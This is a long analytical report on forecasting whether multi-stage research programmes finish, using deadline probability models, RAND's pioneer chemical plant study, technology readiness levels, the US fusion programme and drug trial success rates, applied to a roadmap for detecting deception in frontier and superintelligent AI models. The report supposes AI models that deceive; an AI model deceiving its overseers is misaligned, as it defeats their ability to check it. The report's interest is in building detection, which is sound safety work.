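Comparing the parts with the whole is useful because people contradict themselves more than they realise. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people how likely certain public figures were to take some action. They then asked how likely the action was to succeed, and how likely success would have to be for the person to attempt it. Nearly 64% of the participants gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their other answers, and letting them revise their forecasts removed only a few of the conflicts. A funder who finds a conflict in her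 own estimates should therefore work out which number is wrong before she relies on either.

### Adding a deadline

A roadmap can be sound and still finish too late. A simple way to include time is to treat each stage as a wait of random length, averaging three years, in which the chance of finishing in the next month is always the same. Mathematicians call this an exponential wait. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, the chance of finishing all four within eight years is

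P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6), where m = 8/3

Here *m* is the average number of stages that a team working at this pace would finish in eight years, about 2.7. The part after the minus sign is the probability that the team finishes three or fewer, so its chance of finishing all four is about 28%. For seven stages, the four listed and the three hidden, the sum in brackets continues up to m⁶/720, and the chance falls to about 2%. Adding the three hidden stages halved the chain estimate but cuts this one by a factor of about fourteen.

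The model assumes that every stage succeeds eventually. If the funder thinks each stage has a 0.8 chance of being possible at all, she should multiply the model's result by the chain estimate. That gives about an 11% chance of success by the deadline for four stages and 0.4% for seven. If her 0.8 already meant success by the deadline, multiplying again would count the delay twice.

Assuming a constant chance of finishing suits a search for an idea that might come at any time, but it is less suitable for routine work, where a team that has done most of the job should finish soon. The assumption matters here because four stages of exactly three years each would take twelve years and always miss the deadline. The whole 28% therefore comes from the possibility that some stages take much less time than average.

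The model also treats the average as known and the waits as independent, which is a version of the mistake in the 0.725 example. Suppose the funder thinks the stages are equally likely to average 1.5 years each or 4.5 years each. The overall average is still three years, but her chances rise to 44% for four stages and 15% for seven, because if the field is fast at one stage, it is fast at all of them.

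| Assumptions | Four stages | Seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, three years each on average, eight-year deadline | 28% | 2% |
| The same, but all stages average 1.5 years or all average 4.5 | 44% | 15% |
| The same as the first row, but all stages start at once | 75% | 60% |
| The same as the first row, but two stages take no time | 75% | 13% |
| Two stages take no time, but the deadline is four years | 38% | 1% |

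Starting every stage at once makes a large difference, especially to the longer list. Researchers can't fully do this, because they can't finish learning to detect deception in a frontier model from its parts until someone has identified those parts. But they could start looking for a criterion of deception, or working out what stage four consists of, without waiting for stage two.

People's own estimates of these waits are probably too narrow. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, advanced programming students estimated how long particular projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme tails of their estimates, to which they had assigned only a 1% chance. Splitting the projects into subtasks did not help, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did. Announced plans also seem to run late.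 Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost invariably no.

AI systems that do research may shorten the waits much more for stages one and two, where a team can run an experiment and check the result, than for a stage that has no test of success. Even if AI eliminated two of the waits, the chance of finishing seven stages in eight years would rise only to 13%, because the other five waits would be as long as before.

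The same progress could also bring the first superintelligent system, and therefore the deadline, sooner. If AI eliminated two waits but also cut the available time from eight years to four, the four-stage roadmap's chance would rise from 28% without AI's help to 38%, while the seven-stage roadmap's would fall from 2% to about 1%.

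## Step counts and readiness levels as predictors

Every probability in a chain estimate is somebody's judgement. Engineers who build chemical plants and spacecraft also have to plan around unfinished technology, and some of them have looked for facts to use instead. They count the steps of a process that nobody has run commercially before, or record which tests a component has already passed. Both kinds of fact help predict how a project will turn out, but the evidence comes mostly from finished projects, which limits what a funder can learn from it about the invented roadmap.

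### New steps in chemical plants

In the late 1970s the US government hoped to replace imported oil with liquid fuel made from coal and shale, but the estimated cost of the plants kept rising. The Department of Energy paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why. Too few synthetic-fuel plants existed for a statistical study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used records from 34 companies on 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and mineral plants in North America.

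The researchers divided each plant into blocks, each of which carried out one chemical or physical change. A block counted as a new step if it used technology that nobody had run commercially before. They looked at each plant's output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up, as a percentage of its design capacity. Companies usually assume a figure between 85% and 95%. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 fell short of 85%. The nine plants without any new steps averaged 94%, and the rest averaged 66%.

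Four facts about a plant accounted for most of the differences in output:

Output = 85.77 − 9.69 × N + 0.33 × B − 4.12 × W − 17.91 × S

*N* is the number of new steps. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that engineers knew from earlier plants. These equations describe how much energy and material enter and leave each block, and engineers need them to size the equipment. *W* is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the company had with waste handling during development. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 if it handles liquids or gases.

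Take two imaginary plants. The first handles liquids and has one new step, while the second handles solids and has four.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| New steps | 1, so −9.69 | 4, so −38.76 |
| Balance equations known | 70%, so +23.10 | 20%, so +6.60 |
| Waste-handling difficulty | 2, so −8.24 | 3, so −12.36 |
| Solids | No, so 0 | Yes, so −17.91 |
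| Predicted output | 91% of capacity | 23% of capacity |

A difference of this size can ruin a project. Merrow and colleagues calculated that a shale-oil plant running at 85% of capacity could earn a 15% return by selling its oil for less than $40 a barrel. At 50%, it would have to charge more than $60 to earn the same return.

The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new or the share of money spent on new steps. The researchers attributed this to the blocks' dependence on one another. If one major block fails, the whole plant may have to stop, and adding reliable blocks around a doubtful one does not make it more reliable. After the researchers controlled for new steps, the total number of blocks made no difference, which suggests that proven blocks seldom fail. A long list of stages is therefore not a bad sign if most of them are routine.

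The balance equations surprised the researchers more. New steps alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the equations raised this to 80%. The researchers suspected that the equations reflected where in the plant the new steps came. If the last of ten blocks is new, engineers can work out nearly all the flows from earlier plants. If the first block is new, they have to assume what will come out of it and design all the later blocks around that assumption.

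The study also compared 106 cost estimates, for 40 of the plants, with the plants' final costs. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost and the last ones 93%, excluding the effects of inflation, strikes, new regulations and changes the owners chose to make. Companies conventionally expected the earliest estimates to be within about 40% of the final cost in either direction. Most of the underestimation arose because designers later discovered what the plant needed, such as another unit to remove impurities or a more expensive metal to resist corrosion, and these discoveries nearly always raised the cost. An impurity-removal unit missing from the early drawings is a hidden step, so the 49% partly reflects how much hidden steps can add to the cost of a project that people thought they understood.

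### How far to trust the equation

The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in output among the 43 plants (R-squared = 0.90), and it came within ten percentage points of the true figure for 32 of them. But the researchers derived the equation from these same plants, choosing the four predictors that worked best together from about two dozen, so some of the fit is probably luck. The standard correction for using four predictors lowers R-squared only to 0.89, but it doesn't account for choosing those four from a longer list.

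Company engineers also rated the waste problems after their plants had been running for at least a year. By then they knew how each plant had turned out, which may have influenced the ratings. This possible bias matters less because new steps and balance equations give an R-squared of 0.80 without the other two variables.

Like many linear formulas, the equation gives unrealistic results at the extremes. It predicts that a plant with no new steps, no solids, no waste problems and fully known equations will run at 119% of capacity, and that a solids plant with six new steps, no known equations and the worst waste rating will run at minus 11%.

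A fair test would apply the 1981 numbers to plants outside the sample, preferably before those plants opened. Merrow and colleagues were cautious about using the equation this way. They had more confidence in the direction of each effect than in its exact size, and they suggested that companies fit a similar equation to their own past projects. By 1981 some firms had already begun to add allowances to their estimates because of the research, so anyone testing the companion model of cost growth on later plants without knowing this could correct for the same cost growth twice.

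A more serious limitation for judging the roadmap is that all 44 plants in the sample had been built. Merrow and colleagues describe the decision to move a process from research into planning an actual plant as its most formidable hurdle, and every plant in the sample had cleared it. The project's first phase looked at ten pioneering energy plants. Companies had built only four, and three of those ran poorly. The other six had no performance data to fit an equation to. The study therefore estimates how well a plant will run and what it will cost if it is built, but not whether it can be built, which a funder of the roadmap needs to know first.

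### The nine readiness levels

In the 1970s, NASA began to grade technologies by the tests they had passed, because its mission planners and researchers often disagreed about whether a technology was ready to use. It published a scale of seven technology readiness levels in 1989 and expanded it to nine in 1995. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the US Department of Defense has required the scale in new procurement programmes since 2001. Many other industries have adopted versions of the scale.

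| Level | What somebody has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
| 4 | Tested components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested components in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the environment where the system will operate |
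| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Used the actual system successfully on a real mission |

A "relevant environment" simulates the most important and demanding conditions of real use. For a spacecraft part, this might be a vacuum chamber on the ground, whereas level 7 would require a flight in space.

The US government's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has urged federal agencies to use the scale since 1999. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) recommends that a technology reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before an agency starts to develop a product around it. As evidence, it compares four products. The Comanche helicopter began with key technologies at levels 3 and 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-tank munition began with technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its costs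 grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. A satellite with a level 6 solar array and a car with two features at level 8 had no cost or schedule overruns.

Four products are too few to establish a trend, and these four don't consistently follow one. The munition started with less mature technology than the helicopter but had smaller overruns. GAO adds that changes in scope and funding also hurt the Comanche. Olechowski and colleagues cite broader evidence for the advice, from a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget, while the others ran 20 months late on average and their development costs grew by 32%.

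### Schedule slippage at NASA

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) compared readiness levels with schedule slippage in more detail in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, using records of 28 NASA programmes. They measured slippage as the difference between a programme's final duration and its first estimate, as a percentage of that estimate. Because a programme's components were at different levels, they averaged the levels, giving more weight to components that took more of the budget, and rounded the result down.

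| Level at the start | Average slippage | Time taken by a programme planned for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

The biggest improvement comes between levels 5 and 6, which fits GAO's advice. But each average covers only about six programmes, and programmes at the same level differed widely. At every level, including level 4, at least one finished almost exactly on schedule. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who guessed that those programmes had started with generous estimates. The curve they fitted to the results has an R-squared of 0.94, but that measures how closely the curve follows the five averages. It would predict the result of any single programme far less accurately.

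The paper recommends that managers add a margin to their schedules based on the starting readiness level. A programme that starts at level 6 needs a 43% margin for an 80% chance of finishing on time. The same method gives a margin of about 130% at level 4. Both figures assume that slippage follows a bell-shaped distribution, which the paper uses for illustration because there were too little data to find the real one.

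No programme in the data started below level 4, so the average slippage of about 270% that the curve gives for level 2 is an extrapolation. The figures also describe only how late programmes are when they finish, because a programme that never finishes has no final duration. Slippage is therefore undefined for the Future Combat Systems programme, a US Army project meant to produce 14 weapon systems and an information network. After five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature by GAO's standard, and the government cancelled it in 2011.

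Some records do start at level 1. In *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) analysed how long 19 NASA aeronautical technologies took to move from each level to the next. They measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the time left until level 9, roughly how far a typical technology was from the average. The standard deviation was more than ten years for technologies at level 5 or below and 5.6 years at level 6. They took this as support for GAO's view that risk falls sharply as a technology approaches level 7.

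That drop depends almost entirely on one aircraft, the tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. It took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation of the times El-Khoury and Kenley list is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. The sample also includes only technologies that reached at least level 6, and El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that it cannot be used to forecast whether a programme will be abandoned, which is the main thing a funder would want to forecast for research still at level 1 or 2.

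### How hard is the next level?

The main criticism of readiness levels is that they record what people have demonstrated so far, but not how hard the remaining work will be. The tiltrotor took 22 years to go from level 5 to level 6, while another technology in the same sample took little more than a month.

Olechowski and colleagues heard this complaint when they interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. An engineering manager at BP described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, that needed new valves nobody had tested under the sea. The valves were at level 3, and because BP rated a whole system by its least mature part, the entire blowout preventer dropped to level 3, which alarmed senior managers. The low rating was misleading, because engineers could have raised the valves to level 5 very quickly by testing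 them in a pressure chamber.

The interviews revealed other weaknesses. A manager at John Deere observed that people who favour a technology tend to rate it higher than their colleagues do. Words such as "demonstrated" are ambiguous, so people can disagree about whether a simulation is enough or a physical test is required. Ratings can also fall. Under NASA's rules, a part that has worked on a real mission is at level 9 only if the next mission uses it in the same configuration and environment. If the configuration changes, the same part drops to level 5.

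GAO acknowledges in its guide that a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk or its ability to meet its goals, and that a rating may stay current for only one to six months. Formal assessments may also not help much by themselves. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study that found no significant link between conducting them and programme performance. This is compatible with the results from the 62 defence programmes, because a programme can benefit from mature technology without benefiting from a formal assessment of it.

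Engineers have proposed several remedies. In one, called the advancement degree of difficulty, assessors list the activities needed to reach the next readiness level, then estimate their cost, their duration and the likelihood that they cannot be done. The assessment covers design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations. A simpler version grades the difficulty of the remaining research from 1 to 5. BP used a similar method on a project with more than 500 components, showing managers a chart that divided the components at each readiness level into low, medium and high difficulty. The untested valves would have appeared on such a chart as immature but easy.

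This remedy supplies what the readiness level leaves out, but it relies on judgement. Somebody still has to guess the likelihood that the activities cannot be done, which is one minus the conditional probability in a chain estimate. The guess should be better than one about a whole stage because it concerns named activities with a cost and a duration, but the assessment can't begin if nobody can name them.

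Another remedy is to rate the connections between components, which often fail even when the components work. Integration readiness levels run from 0, where nobody has planned to connect two components, to 9, where the connection has worked in real operation. To reach level 2, engineers must know what each component will pass to the other. Some researchers have combined the readiness of all the components and connections into a single score for the system. Systems engineers at John Deere tried this and gave up because they thought the mathematics did not work. But GAO reports that several development programmes have used the method successfully, though it has a much shorter record than the original scale.

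### Placing the four stages

RAND's equation gives a meaningless result for the invented roadmap, because it predicts a percentage of design capacity and a roadmap has no design capacity. The four listed stages and the three hidden ones identified earlier make seven new steps, and nobody knows any of the flows between them from an earlier working system. With the waste handling and solids terms set to zero, the equation gives 18%. But those two terms have no obvious equivalents in a roadmap, and even the count of seven is doubtful, since nobody knows how many steps are inside "use this".

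The reasoning behind the balance equations applies better to the roadmap. Each later stage works only if the one before it supplies enough of what it needs. Stage three needs readable parts that account for a certain share of a model's activity, and stage four needs a detector that misses no more than a certain number of deceptions. Nobody has measured either requirement in a working system. The first stage is also new, and a new first stage is what left RAND's engineers making assumptions about all the later ones. A funder would learn more from asking what each of these quantities is, and whether it was measured, calculated or assumed, than from counting the stages.

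Readiness levels fit the roadmap more easily, at least at the beginning. Stages one and two concern the same technology, a method for finding readable parts, at two points on the readiness scale. Suppose stage one has succeeded and nobody has started on the rest.

| What the roadmap needs | Current level | What would raise it by one level |
|---|---|---|
| A method for finding readable parts | 4 | Testing it on a frontier model, as in stage two |
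| A detector for planted lies | 2 | Catching lies that somebody has planted in a small model |
| A detector for deception in general | 2 | An experiment in which somebody can establish independently whether the model was deceiving anyone |
| A way to make superintelligent systems safe with the detector | 1 at most | Choosing an application, such as blocking a model's release or retraining it |

The two detectors have the same rating, but assessing how hard each would be to advance would distinguish them. For the planted lies, researchers could list the models to train, the computing time to buy and the months of work needed. For deception in general, they would first have to find the missing criterion, and they could only guess at the cost or completion date of that step.

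The first technology's rating of 4 is uncertain because stage four is unspecified. GAO points out that assessors cannot rate a technology above the lowest levels without information about the system it will join and the environment it will work in. The stage one method might already deserve a 9 as a tool for studying small models, because researchers have used it successfully for that purpose. But it might deserve a 3 as a component of a safety system for superintelligent models, if that system needed a far more complete account of a model's activity than the method can give.

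Developers keep replacing their frontier models, and the new ones may differ in design and training as well as size. Under NASA's rule about changed configurations, even a detector that had been shown to work on one model would fall back to about level 5 on the next, and someone would have to test it again. A funder should therefore ask which models a claimed level refers to and when the team reached it.

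A low rating is no reason to refuse to fund research, because GAO's threshold is meant for decisions about building products. The threshold matters much more to a company deciding whether to build a superintelligent system and rely on stage four to make it safe. Level 6 would require demonstrating the safety method under the most demanding conditions it will face, which here means on a system far more capable than the people testing it. Engineers can reproduce the vacuum of space in a chamber on the ground before a launch, but nobody has yet proposed an equivalent test for stage four. A demonstration on a real superintelligent system would come too late to inform the decision to build it.

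## Fusion power and drug development as records of unfinished programmes

Records of fusion power and drug development are more useful here than records of finished plants and spacecraft, which cannot show how often programmes stall. Physicists have tried to generate electricity from nuclear fusion since the early 1950s, and nobody has yet built a fusion power station. They named most of the difficult late stages decades ago, but those stages are still open problems. Drug developers, by contrast, can write out the whole testing procedure on the first day because regulators prescribe each stage, but a drug that does well in an early test often fails in a later one.

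### The American fusion plan of 1976

In a fusion reaction, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, heated to about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles that loses its heat if it touches a wall. Most designs confine it with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. In the main alternative, inertial confinement, lasers compress a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart. The first big milestone for both is scientific breakeven, where fusion releases as much energy as it took to create the conditions for it.

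*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), sets out the whole route to a demonstration reactor and gives a date for reaching it at each of several levels of effort.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Perhaps never | No estimate |
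| Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate plan costs more than the accelerated one because the government would have to pay the laboratories' running costs for more years.

The planners asked what to build after their existing machines, and they also worked backwards from a finished reactor to what it would require. The second exercise produced 21 areas of work, four in physics and 17 in engineering, including materials, tritium, maintenance and cost. They planned the late stages more thoroughly than most roadmaps do, with a series of tests for each area, from early trials to full-scale prototypes.

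The planners said less about failure. At the aggressive level, good results would bring the reactor forward from 1998 to 1995, and disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If the tokamak's prospects looked poor at a 1979 review, the planners would reassess it in 1982, but they gave no reactor date for that case.

The plan's dates depended on money that Congress mostly did not provide. *Data for Figures*, from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, lists the actual budgets with price indices. Converted to 1978 dollars, the budgets compare with the plan as follows.

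| Year | Moderate plan | Aggressive plan | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303 million | $410 million | $332 million |
| 1982 | $403 million | $755 million | $297 million |
| 1984 | $413 million | $650 million | $264 million |
| 1986 | $506 million | $794 million | $181 million |

Congress endorsed the goal in 1980, when it passed an act calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, at a cost of $20 billion over 20 years. The government never implemented the act, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). The energy crisis was ending, and the Department of Energy (1985) explained in a new plan that fusion had become less urgent. ERAB (1986), an official advisory board, then noted that the plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype demonstration, the last stage of the roadmap, which ERDA had described in detail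 ten years earlier.

In the 1990s Congress cut the fusion budget by a third in one year, from $365 million to $244 million, and told the Department of Energy to stop working to a schedule. It later ordered the closure of the largest American tokamak and withdrew the United States from ITER, an international project to build a much bigger one. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, read 42 years of committee reports and found that Congress never questioned the ultimate value of fusion, even while cutting its funding. Official support for a goal is therefore weak evidence that anyone will fund its last stage.

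### The stages after breakeven

A fusion power station requires much more than a plasma that passes breakeven. Fusing deuterium with tritium produces helium and a neutron, which carries about 80% of the energy. The neutron has no charge, so magnets cannot confine it and it hits the surrounding structure. Over time, neutrons displace atoms in the metal and leave helium inside it, and this damage can make the metal swell or turn brittle. *Fusion* (1979), a GAO report to Congress, estimated that a reactor's inner wall would last ten years or less with the materials then available. ERDA had planned a reactor costing about $500 million to test materials and components. The US never built it, and no existing facility exposes materials to neutrons of the right energy at the intensity of a power station.

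Another problem is that tritium fuel hardly occurs in nature and has a half-life of about 12 years, so a power station would have to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium in a "blanket" around the plasma. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one. A station producing a gigawatt of fusion power all year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock. Nobody has yet run a reactor on tritium that it bred itself.

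A power station must also run for months. Tokamaks need an electric current through the plasma, and operators usually drive it with a transformer, which works only in pulses. Particle beams and radio waves can sustain the current for longer, but they consume power. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England each produced more than 10 megawatts of fusion power in the 1990s, though Dean notes that they were designed to sustain it for only a few seconds. In 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes without producing significant fusion power. A power station needs to sustain high fusion power for long periods in a single machine, which must also have a durable wall and a blanket that breeds tritium.

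The list of problems has hardly changed since 1976. For 2027 the Department of Energy names six core challenges: structural materials, plasma-facing components, plasma confinement, the fuel cycle, blankets, and integrating everything in a working plant. All six have counterparts among ERDA's 21 areas of 1976. The planners correctly identified the problems they would have to solve, but they could not tell from this how long the work would take.

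### Money or physics

Dean blames a lack of money for most of the delay. He argued in 2004 that a smaller American tokamak proposed around 1990 would probably have achieved ignition, a plasma that keeps itself hot, by then if Congress had paid for it. He had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, so he had a reason to defend it. But the figures support him in one respect, because nobody ever tried the plan as written. Its 1998 date depended on a certain budget, which never came, so the absence of a reactor does not refute the forecast.

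The earlier forecasts are harder to excuse. In the 1950s researchers expected a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1970 officials told Congress that they would prove magnetic fusion scientifically feasible by 1980, and in 1973 they said they were slightly ahead of schedule and would reach breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 they had moved the breakeven forecast to the mid-1980s, even though funding had grown fast. GAO points out that fusion funding from 1974 to 1979 was nearly one and a half times the total for the previous 23 years.

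TFTR is a fairer test of the plan because Congress did fund it. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, a modest delay for such a machine. The Department of Energy expected it to reach breakeven, but its best result, in 1994, was 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating. JET did better in 1997, with 16 megawatts from 24. Dean describes both machines as having approximated breakeven, which overstates TFTR's result, since its fusion power was only about a quarter of its heating power.

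Foreign programmes also make it difficult to blame Congress alone. OTA estimated that the European Community put about 31,000 person-years into fusion in 1984, compared with 25,000 for the United States. Congress did not control European funding, yet Europe built no demonstration reactor either. However, Europe never spent at the rate ERDA had called for, which weakens the comparison.

Some critics doubted that anyone would want a finished fusion reactor. Experts from the electricity industry told GAO in 1979 that the tokamak might be too complicated to make an economical power station. The MIT engineer Lawrence Lidsky, whose suggestions ERDA had acknowledged in 1976, later argued in "The Trouble with Fusion" that a reactor burning deuterium and tritium would be too big, complex and expensive to compete. Stacey's *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) answered him and several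 other critics point by point.

Physics probably caused most of the delay up to breakeven, since the programme had funding but the plasma did not behave as expected. The machines that were supposed to follow were never built because of a lack of money. Nobody knows what they would have revealed about walls, blankets and continuous operation, so we cannot conclude whether full funding would have delivered fusion by 1998.

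### Forecasts of fusion and its position in late 2026

According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. Shutaro Takeda, a researcher at Kyoto University, tested this in a 2023 review of 45 publications that predicted when fusion would arrive. He and two colleagues fitted a curve to the predictions, and he summarises the result in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away*. Scientists' typical estimate of the time until the first fusion electricity was 19.3 years three decades before the review, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years at the time of the review.

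Adding these waits to the years in which they were predicted gives expected dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date moved back by nearly two decades, then by another decade, and then stayed the same. That is encouraging, although it shows only that opinions have settled. The reviewers could not search the literature systematically, they counted offhand remarks along with technical assessments, and Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion company.

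Fusion finally reached breakeven with lasers on 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. In 1979 officials had expected inertial fusion to reach breakeven between 1984 and 1988, and during construction the facility's builders were aiming for about 2010.

The 2022 shot met the decades-old definition of breakeven but left most of the named problems unsolved. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules to the target. GAO had reported in 1979 that a commercial reactor would need a target to return more than 20 times the energy the laser delivered, and the 2022 shot returned 1.5 times. A power station would also have to fire about ten times a second. Most researchers in 1979 thought that glass lasers, the type used in California, would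 overheat at anything like that rate.

ITER, under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds, but it will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the first plasma was due in 2018, then in 2025, and that under a plan announced in 2024 the first fusion experiments, using only deuterium, are due in 2035. Experiments with tritium are to follow in 2039.

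Assembly is going well. Crews installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections almost six months early because they were getting faster with practice. *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (罗, Xinhua, 2026) describes the installation of the seventh in late November, with about five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. Engineers know how to lower a 1,100-tonne section into a pit, so they can get faster by repeating it, but nobody can practise running a breeding blanket in the same way.

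Private companies expect to go faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a compact tokamak called SPARC, raised another $1 billion in August (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Shankland (2026) says in the company's blog post *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC will be the second machine in the world to pass breakeven. Governments are planning again too, and France announced a ten-year strategy in November (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) disputes publicity suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive within 10 to 20 years. SPARC may well show whether a tokamak can pass breakeven, but it has no breeding blanket and will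 not run continuously, so the company has left those problems to its next machine.

### Success rates in drug trials

After laboratory and animal tests, a drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

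The trade association BIO and two data companies published success rates for the decade to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

| Stage | Share of drugs that moved on |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 91% |
| All four | 7.9% |

*Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) gives a higher overall success rate, 13.8%, based on records of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. Part of the difference comes from the method. Databases often lack records of early trials, so the paper assumes that a drug seen in a later phase must have passed the earlier ones. It puts success at 66% in phase 1 and 59% in phase 3. The overall rate varies by disease, from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

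Phase 2 is the hardest stage because it is usually the first to test whether the drug helps people who have the disease. A drug can pass phase 1 by being harmless, so treating a pass as a sign that the drug works would be the first-step fallacy. Failures in phase 3 are more surprising because those drugs had already shown promise in patients. But phase 2 trials are small enough for luck to matter, and they often measure a proxy, such as a change in the blood or on a brain scan, instead of the outcome patients care about.

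Fusion researchers, however, never had rates like these. A company with ten unrelated drugs entering phase 1, each with an 8% chance of approval, has about a 57% chance of getting at least one approved. If all ten target the same suspected cause of a disease, they may all fail together.

### Drugs against amyloid

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid. In *Alzheimer's Disease: The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, Hardy and Higgins (1992) proposed that the build-up of amyloid causes the other damage and eventually the dementia. Genetic evidence gave this hypothesis some support, because certain inherited mutations that affect amyloid cause the disease unusually early.

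In 1999 Dale Schenk and colleagues at the company Elan tested a vaccine against amyloid in mice engineered to develop plaques. Vaccinated young mice developed hardly any plaques, and older mice had fewer than before. Elan then tried the vaccine on patients but stopped in 2002, after about 6% of those vaccinated developed brain inflammation. Clive Holmes and colleagues followed the participants and reported in 2008 that several had died with severe dementia despite having almost no plaques left.

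Other approaches failed too. Patients on semagacestat, which reduced amyloid production, got worse faster than those on a placebo, and Eli Lilly stopped the trials in 2010. Two antibodies, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, did not meet their main endpoints in phase 3 trials in 2012. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's Disease Drug-Development Pipeline*, counted 244 compounds of all kinds in trials between 2002 and 2012. Regulators had approved only memantine, which does not act on amyloid.

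Supporters of the hypothesis had several explanations. The drugs might have come too late in the disease or removed too little amyloid. Some participants might also have lacked the target, since brain scans suggested that about a quarter of the people with mild dementia in the solanezumab trials had no plaques. Lilly tested this last explanation with another solanezumab trial, this time only in people with confirmed amyloid, and it failed in 2016. But solanezumab acts on loose amyloid and leaves the plaques largely alone, so the trial did not test whether removing plaques would help.

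Aducanumab did remove plaques. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure, then found in the fuller data that patients in one trial had declined more slowly while those in the other had not. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021 against the view of its outside advisers. It accepted plaque removal as a proxy for patients' health, although the connection between the two was disputed. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

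The next two antibodies produced clearer evidence. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), Christopher van Dyck and colleagues gave 1,795 people either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months and rated their dementia on a scale from 0 to 18. Those on the placebo worsened by 1.66 points and those on the drug by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. In a similar trial of 1,736 people, donanemab reduced the decline by 0.7 points. American regulators fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024.

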